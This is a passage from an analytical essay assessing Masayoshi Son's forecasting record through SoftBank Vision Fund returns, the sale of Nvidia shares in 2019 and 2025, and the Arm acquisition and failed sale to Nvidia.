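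Some of the Vision Funds' investments did very well. The first fund paid about $680 million for its shares in DoorDash, a food delivery company, and they were worth more than $11 billion on the day it listed in December 2020. According to SoftBank's *Q1 FY2026 Data Sheet* (2026), shares in the South Korean online retailer Coupang that cost $1.4 billion were worth $5.0 billion in June 2026. A stake in Lenskart, which sells glasses in India, cost $0.2 billion and was worth $0.9 billion.

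Several losses were larger. SoftBank's shares in the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi cost $12.1 billion and were worth $3.2 billion in June 2026. Its stake in the payments company Klarna had fallen from $1.7 billion to $0.3 billion. Katerra, which tried to make construction more like manufacturing, went bankrupt in 2021 after SoftBank had invested about $2 billion.

The loss on DiDi is weak evidence that Son misjudged the technology. He was right about ride-hailing in China, where DiDi now has more than 70% of the market and 749 million people use its services in a year. But he paid a very high price, and Chinese regulators removed DiDi's app from stores days after the company listed in 2021.

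The funds' annual results swung widely. They lost $17.7 billion in the year to March 2020 (Fortune, 2020) and had their best year the following year. They then lost about $27 billion in the year to March 2022 and $32 billion in the year to March 2023, each a record loss. By June 2025 they had made only about $5 billion since 2017, according to Outlook Business' *How Swiggy Helped Lift SoftBank Vision Fund 2’s Financials in Q1 FY26*.

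A single company, OpenAI, changed SoftBank's overall results. Quartz (2026) reported that SoftBank's stake had cost $34.6 billion by March 2026 and was worth $79.6 billion, a gain of $45 billion. SoftBank invested another $10 billion in April, and apart from that addition, the stake's value stayed flat through June. The last column below shows the totals from SoftBank's *Investor Briefing* (2026) minus the OpenAI gain. All figures are before fees and taxes.

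| Results from launch to June 30, 2026 | Invested | Gain or loss | Without OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Fund 1 | $87.8 billion | +$29.1 billion | +$29.1 billion |
| Vision Fund 2 | $110.7 billion | +$20.5 billion | about −$24.5 billion |
| Latin America funds | $7.5 billion | −$1.0 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| All funds | $206.1 billion | +$48.5 billion | about +$3.5 billion |

Without OpenAI, the funds gained about 2% in total on roughly $161 billion over nine years, so the other several hundred implied predictions, taken together, roughly broke even. Leaving out the best investment is a harsh test, since most venture funds depend on a few winners. But the OpenAI gain is still unrealized. OpenAI's latest funding round reportedly values the company at $1.25 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026), and SoftBank's gain would roughly double at that price.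 The funds lost ¥81.6 billion, or about $0.5 billion, in the quarter to September, according to IANS's *SoftBank reports $7.1 billion quarterly loss as AI investment concerns weigh* (2026), but this hardly changes the total.

Alex Clavel, the head of the funds, calls their early focus on AI "prescient" in *Investing with Conviction to Lead the ASI Era* (2026), but the record in the data sheet is less flattering. SoftBank first invested in OpenAI in the summer of 2024, seven years after the first fund opened and well after ChatGPT had become famous. The first fund sold its large stake in the chipmaker Nvidia in 2019.

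The investments have not paid off in every industry either. SoftBank sorts the companies that Fund 1 still owns into nine sectors, and only the consumer sector, which includes ByteDance and Coupang, is in profit. Transport is down by $9.5 billion. In Fund 2, only the enterprise sector is up, because it contains OpenAI. The other 84 companies in that sector are down by roughly $9 billion in total. AI could still transform transport or medicine, but so far SoftBank's companies in those sectors have not made it money by using AI to do so.

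The data sheet also allows an estimate of the hit rate. At the end of June 2026 the two main funds held shares in 36 listed companies. Nine of these, or one in four, were clear successes, up by about $0.1 billion or more. Another 17 were down by that much, and the other ten had roughly broken even. This is only a rough guide, because the sample leaves out companies the funds had sold, including big successes such as DoorDash and failures such as Katerra.

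### The forecast of 15 failures

In the spring of 2020 Son made an unusually modest forecast about the first fund. In March he told investors that about 15% of its companies would fail. In May he predicted that 15 of its 88 companies would go bankrupt, another 15 would succeed and "about 60" would do so-so, according to Business Insider. He was partly describing the present, since the fund had already marked down 47 of its investments and marked up only 26 (Inman, 2020).

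Son set no deadline, and SoftBank doesn't publish a count of failures. Its list of current holdings still includes Zume, a pizza robot maker that closed in 2023. At least six of the companies have gone bankrupt or shut down since March 2020: the lender Greensill, Katerra, Zume, WeWork, the window maker View and the indoor farming company Plenty. Others survive at a small fraction of their former value. The successes are harder to count because he did not define success, though DoorDash, Coupang and ByteDance surely qualify.

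Son probably overestimated how many of the Vision Fund's companies would go bankrupt, but he was right that most would disappoint. This is one of his better forecasts, and it is much more cautious in tone than the others. He expected about one company in six across the portfolio to thrive, but he sounded certain when he spoke about a single company, as with WeWork.

### Good returns from poor predictions

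One big success can outweigh nine failures, so an investor can make a fortune with a hit rate of 10%. If a success returns M times the stake and a failure returns nothing, the investment makes money on average when the probability of success is above 1/M, which is 1% for a hundredfold return. Paying $20 million for part of Alibaba would have been reasonable even for someone who gave it a 1% chance of success, so the investment is poor evidence that Son knew it would succeed.

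Venture investors use this arithmetic to answer complaints about their failures. Son made the same argument to Forbes, saying that 15 bankruptcies would be acceptable if 15 or more companies were to "break out", according to AgFunderNews' *SoftBank’s Masayoshi Son predicts bankruptcy for 15 Vision Fund portfolio cos*. It is a convincing defence of his investing in 2000. The gain on Alibaba would cover five losses the size of the one on WeWork, and an investor who never has a failure is probably turning down too many long shots.

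The argument that one huge success can pay for many failures is a weaker defence of the Vision Fund, which bought companies that were already large and so had much less room to grow. Son said in Riyadh in October 2019 that he looked for unicorns, private companies worth more than $1 billion, that were "number ones" in their categories. If WeWork had doubled in value after January 2019, it would have been worth $94 billion, an extraordinary success for an office company, but an investment that can only double has to succeed more than half the time to make money. Son had sketched a future value of $10 trillion for WeWork, 213 times the $47 billion valuation at which he invested. With a payoff that large, a chance of 1 in 200 would have been enough, so the case for investing at that valuation depended heavily on his own sketch.

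The defence also applies only to his returns. People can sensibly prepare for an unlikely event or invest in an unlikely success, but they need the forecaster to tell them it is unlikely, and Son usually says he is sure.

### Do people who call big hits forecast well?

A spectacular success may be a sign of bad judgement. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010) reached this conclusion in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* with a mathematical model, then tested it in two laboratory experiments and on real forecasts by professional economists.

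In the model, forecasters see imperfect signs of what will happen. A sensible forecaster discounts a striking sign, because extreme outcomes are rare and the sign is often misleading. A forecaster who overreacts takes it at face value and predicts extremes much more often. He is usually wrong, but he is more likely to have predicted an extreme event when one occurs.

For example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 young companies will become giants. A careful forecaster names 5 companies and gets 2 right, while a bold one names 200 and gets 8 right. The bold forecaster has made 192 false predictions and the careful one only 3. But if someone was equally likely beforehand to be either forecaster, and all you learn is that he picked a particular giant, the odds are four to one that he is the bold one.

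The forecasts came from the Wall Street Journal's twice-yearly survey of economists, which covered figures such as inflation and interest rates. Denrell and Fang counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. Economists who correctly predicted more of these extremes tended to be less accurate overall, and the one who correctly predicted the most had the worst overall record.

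This part of the evidence is weak. As the trading blog Daily Speculations complained, the data run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005, so they cover about seven surveys and few extreme events. The economists also had to forecast whatever the newspaper asked about, whereas Son chooses his subjects. The argument from the model is stronger, since it assumes only that extreme outcomes are rare and that some people predict them too readily.

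Son fits the description of the bold forecaster fairly well. He invested in Alibaba while buying stakes in hundreds of internet companies, most of which had little success. Denrell warned in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Harvard Business Review, 2013) that a visionary's famous success is likely to be "his one hit among many failures", and that luck leads to more luck. Alibaba gave Son the reputation and much of the money for his later investments. In 2016 SoftBank sold about $10 billion of its Alibaba shares shortly before it bought Arm.

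But Son has had more than one hit. He made separate decisions to back Yahoo and the iPhone, and the iPhone required a single very large commitment, so he could not have succeeded by backing hundreds of phones. Denrell and Fang's warning matters most when a success is all we know about a forecaster. Son's failures are also public, so we do not need to infer his accuracy from Alibaba alone.

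## The sale of Nvidia and the failed sale of Arm

Son's investments in two chip companies show how far he acted on his own predictions. In 2017, while he was telling audiences that machines would overtake people, the Vision Fund owned part of Nvidia, whose chips contributed more than any others to progress in AI. The fund sold its shares in early 2019 and missed nearly all of their rise. Son bought Arm in 2016 and agreed to sell it in 2020, but the sale failed because regulators opposed it.

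### Nvidia's chips and the first stake

Nvidia became known for its graphics processors for video games. Drawing a scene requires calculating the color of millions of dots at once, so these chips have thousands of small processing units that work in parallel. Training a neural network also consists mostly of simple calculations that can run in parallel. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto used two Nvidia gaming cards to train a network that won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and other AI researchers soon adopted the same chips. Games still brought in more than half of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2019, and data centers only about a quarter.

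SoftBank disclosed in May 2017 that it owned Nvidia shares, without saying how many. The Japan Times (2017) reported a stake worth about $4 billion, which would be 4.9% of the company, just below the level at which American rules require disclosure. SoftBank's *Earnings Results for the 9-month Period ended December 31, 2018* (2019) gives the cost of the stake as $2.9 billion, an average of $105 a share.

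The Vision Fund protected most of these shares with a collar, a combination of put and call options. It bought put options, which gave it the right to sell the shares at an average of $218 even if the market price was lower. It covered most of the cost of the puts by selling call options, which gave other investors the right to buy the shares from it at around $300. The fund therefore gave up any gain above about $300 on those shares.

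Nvidia's shares then fell from $281 at the end of September 2018 to $134 at the end of December. Cryptocurrency miners had been buying graphics cards in bulk but stopped when coin prices crashed, leaving Nvidia with unsold inventory. The fall cost the fund $4 billion, but the options made back $2.9 billion.

According to SoftBank's *Consolidated Financial Report For the Nine-month Period Ended December 31, 2018* (2019), the fund decided on January 10, 2019 to exit its Nvidia investment. It sold the unhedged shares on January 22. Three days later it closed the collar and handed over the remaining shares to repay a loan. On January 28 Nvidia cut its sales forecast and its shares fell 14% in a day, so at first the timing looked excellent.

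The fund got back $5.5 billion in total, nearly twice the cost. Of this, $1.7 billion repaid borrowing, $0.5 billion went to investors who received a fixed return, and $3.3 billion went to the fund's ordinary investors, who had put in $0.7 billion.

### What the shares would be worth now

The stake was worth $3.63 billion at the end of 2018, DCD reported. At $134 a share, that is about 27 million shares, which Nvidia's four-for-one split in 2021 and ten-for-one split in 2024 would have turned into 1.08 billion. The shares traded at $136.81 on December 4, 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026), so the stake would have been worth about $148 billion. At the closing price of $154.57 a few days earlier, reported in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Ends at $154.57 With Volume at 0.21 Times Five-Day Average* (2026), it would have been worth $167 billion.

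At the lower price, the fund gave up about $142 billion, nearly three times what all of SoftBank's funds had gained by June 2026. Outside investors would have received some of this. Son estimated that SoftBank would keep about 60% of the fund's gains, so its share would have been roughly $85 billion, or six times its loss on WeWork.

This assumes that the fund held every share for almost eight years, which would have taken unusual patience. Nvidia's shares didn't get back to $218 until late 2019, and they lost about two thirds of their value between November 2021 and October 2022. The stake would have been worth about $18 billion when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the other $130 billion would have come after that.

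### Why did he sell?

Son presented the sale as an example of good fund management. In his talk to investors on February 6, 2019, transcribed in Alpha Spread's *SoftBank Group Corp*, he described the collar as insurance that had let the fund recover its cash safely. He was also answering a complaint that he never sold anything. He said he had kept most of his Alibaba shares because the company's sales were still growing by 40% and he believed it would keep growing.

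He gave no such reason for wanting to keep Nvidia, though he spent much of the same talk on AI. He called it the biggest revolution in human history and said computing power would grow a million-fold in 30 years, naming graphics processors as one possible source. He also predicted AI companies would take over the list of the world's ten most valuable companies. That was a good prediction, and Nvidia reached the top of the list in June 2024.

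SoftBank and the Vision Fund had other money available when the Nvidia stake was sold, which matters because a forced sale would tell us little about what Son believed. The fund's investors had promised another $49 billion that it had not yet called on, enough for about seven more quarters at its usual pace. SoftBank itself had just raised ¥2.3 trillion by listing its phone company, and on the day it announced the Nvidia sale, it also announced plans to spend up to ¥600 billion (about $5.5 billion) on its own shares. Some people still thought at the time that SoftBank needed the money. 24/7 Wall St. (2019) called it a weaker shareholder that needed funds for payouts and other investments, and Kelleher (2019), in *Softbank Sells Off Its $3.6B Stake in Nvidia, Mulls Raising More Capital*, reported that it was considering raising more for the Vision Fund.

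Ordinary risk management is a better explanation, but it explains the collar more easily than the sale. Fortune (2024) wrote that Son sold after a drop in the shares threatened his fund. But by January 2019 the collar had offset most of that drop, and the options were worth about $2.2 billion. The fund could have cashed them in and kept the shares, but it would have had to repay a loan of about $5.7 billion. After using the option money, it would have needed another $3.5 billion, close to the market value of the stake. Keeping the shares would therefore have amounted to buying them again at the current price, which the fund chose not to do.

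The decision to sell Nvidia implied that the money would do better elsewhere. In the same month, SoftBank put more money into WeWork at a valuation of $47 billion, when all of Nvidia was worth less than $100 billion. Son seems to have expected the profits from AI to go mainly to companies that used it in industries such as transport and property, rather than to the maker of the chips. He was right that AI would be important, but Nvidia made money from it before those companies did.

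He may also have had little idea when it would happen. In the February talk he predicted that self-driving cars would fill New York's Fifth Avenue within ten years, then added that it might take five more, which was "just about rounding error for me". Such uncertainty gives an investor good reason to sell a volatile share at a profit, but the sale is harder to reconcile with his forecasts that name specific years.

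Nobody publicly forecast at the time that Nvidia would rise forty-fold. The cryptocurrency crash was a problem for its business, and some data center customers were delaying orders. But professional analysts were still hopeful. Their average target price was $227, about 50% above the market price of about $152 on the day SoftBank announced the sale, according to 24/7 Wall St.

The sale is only one decision, but it is fairly strong evidence that in early 2019 Son did not expect AI to create enormous demand for Nvidia's chips within a few years. The investment doubled in under two years, which is a good result, and the hedge was skilful. An ordinary investor can also fairly say that nobody saw the boom coming. That excuse works less well for Son, because he claims to foresee such booms decades ahead.

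### The second stake

SoftBank later bought back into Nvidia. Fortune (2025) reported that it held about $1 billion of shares at the end of 2024 and $3 billion at the end of March 2025. Adjusted for stock splits, the price it paid was roughly 20 times its earlier sale price.

SoftBank sold Nvidia shares again in October 2025, this time 32.1 million of them at about $182 each. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Sells Nvidia Stake for $5.8 Billion to Fund AI Bets* (2025) listed data centers and robot factories among the projects that Son was selling assets to pay for, though his spending on OpenAI got most of the attention. The shares would have been worth $4.4 billion on December 4, 2026, so SoftBank has avoided a loss of about $1.4 billion, but whether the sale was wise depends on what OpenAI turns out to be worth.

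Son has expressed regret about both of his sales of Nvidia shares. At an event in Tokyo in November 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the audience that Son had once been the company's largest shareholder, though he had been about the fourth largest. Son pretended to weep on Huang's shoulder, and Huang offered to cry with him (瞰见·Ai (2026), in *卖掉印钞机英伟达，借最贵的钱保OpenAI份额*). Son said he had also been in tears over the 2025 sale, and that he sold to fund AI investments he considered more central, not because he had lost faith in chips (财富气象台 (2026), in *孙正义清仓英伟达转投OpenAI，这步棋是不是走亏了？*).

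A need for cash explains the 2025 sale much more convincingly than the 2019 one, because SoftBank had promised OpenAI tens of billions of dollars and was borrowing heavily to pay. The 2025 sale is therefore weak evidence of Son's opinion of Nvidia, but it implies that he expected OpenAI to do better.

### Arm and the deal with Nvidia

SoftBank bought Arm for $32 billion in 2016. Arm collects a royalty on each chip that other companies make from its designs. Son justified the price with his forecast of a trillion connected devices. Fortune reported that he told an audience in Barcelona in February 2017, "This is why I spent $32 billion to acquire ARM". When he agreed to buy Arm, Nvidia was worth less than $30 billion.

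Arm grew slowly at first. Its sales for the last nine months of 2018 were $1.32 billion, slightly less than a year earlier, and it was spending heavily on engineers. In February 2019, SoftBank said Arm's customers were on track to ship 100 billion chips from 2017 through 2020. They had shipped 38.6 billion in the first seven quarters, so they needed to ship about 24% more per quarter over the remaining nine. They shipped a little over 90 billion in total, missing the target by less than 10%.

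In September 2020 SoftBank agreed to sell Arm to Nvidia for up to $40 billion. Nvidia would pay $12 billion in cash and $21.5 billion in its own shares. The rest would go to Arm's staff or depend on Arm's results. The deal excluded Arm's internet-of-things services business, which Nvidia did not want. Son told investors that about two thirds of the payment would be in shares, priced at about $488 each, according to AllMind's *Q3 2021 SoftBank Group Corp Earnings Presentation*.

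Less than two years after selling 27 million Nvidia shares, Son was ready to accept about 44 million in the proposed sale of Arm, at more than twice the price. The deal would have made him one of Nvidia's largest shareholders. He had evidently changed his mind about the company well before ChatGPT, which complicates the story that he had little confidence in it.

Regulators stopped Son from selling Arm to Nvidia. Many of Nvidia's competitors depend on Arm's designs, and the US Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021 to block the deal, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm to hold back its rivals. Britain and the European Union had also opened detailed investigations. The companies abandoned the deal in February 2022, and SoftBank kept a deposit of $1.25 billion. SoftBank listed Arm on the Nasdaq exchange in September 2023 at $51 a share, which valued Arm at about $54 billion, and kept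 around 90% of the shares.

After the splits, the 44 million Nvidia shares would have become 1.76 billion, worth about $240 billion on December 4, 2026. Including the cash, SoftBank and the Vision Fund would have had about $250 billion. Keeping Arm was better only if Arm is now worth more than roughly $280 billion.

Arm was probably worth more than that in June 2026. SoftBank valued its holdings, after debt, at ¥74 trillion, or more than $450 billion, and those other than Arm were probably worth less than $200 billion. This puts Arm at about $300 billion or more, at least nine times what Son paid. 财富气象台 noted that SoftBank had also raised its loan against Arm shares from $8.5 billion in 2023 to $25 billion. Chip shares fell sharply in the autumn, so Arm may have been worth less by December. It is unclear whether the regulators cost SoftBank money or saved it some.

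### Was he right about Arm for the reason he gave?

Arm has been one of Son's best investments, but its value rose by only about 70% in the seven years between the purchase and the listing. Nearly all of the gain came in the AI boom that followed.

Connected devices account for most of the chips built on Arm's designs but little of Arm's revenue. In the third quarter of 2018, 63% of the chips that Arm's customers shipped used its Cortex-M designs, which go into simple devices, and 18% used Cortex-A, which runs phones and servers. From April to September 2018, Arm earned $546 million in royalties while its customers shipped 11.8 billion chips, an average of 4.6 cents per chip. At that rate, a trillion chips over 20 years would bring in $46 billion before costs, and the simple chips that Son was counting on earn less than the average.

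Phones and data centers mattered far more. When Arm listed in 2023, phones and other consumer electronics brought in over half of its royalties. Arm has since raised its royalty rates with newer designs, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have built their own server processors on its technology. Nvidia pairs its processor, Grace, with its AI chips. Investors now value Arm largely as a supplier to AI data centers.

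Son deserves some credit for this. He linked Arm to machine intelligence from the start, and SoftBank's February 2019 report listed servers and machine learning among the markets it was pursuing. But the argument he backed with numbers, about a trillion connected devices, was wrong. His profit as an investor stands whatever the reason for it, but he gets only partial credit as a forecaster because he chose a company that could benefit from several different futures, and the one that made it valuable was not the one he had described in most detail.
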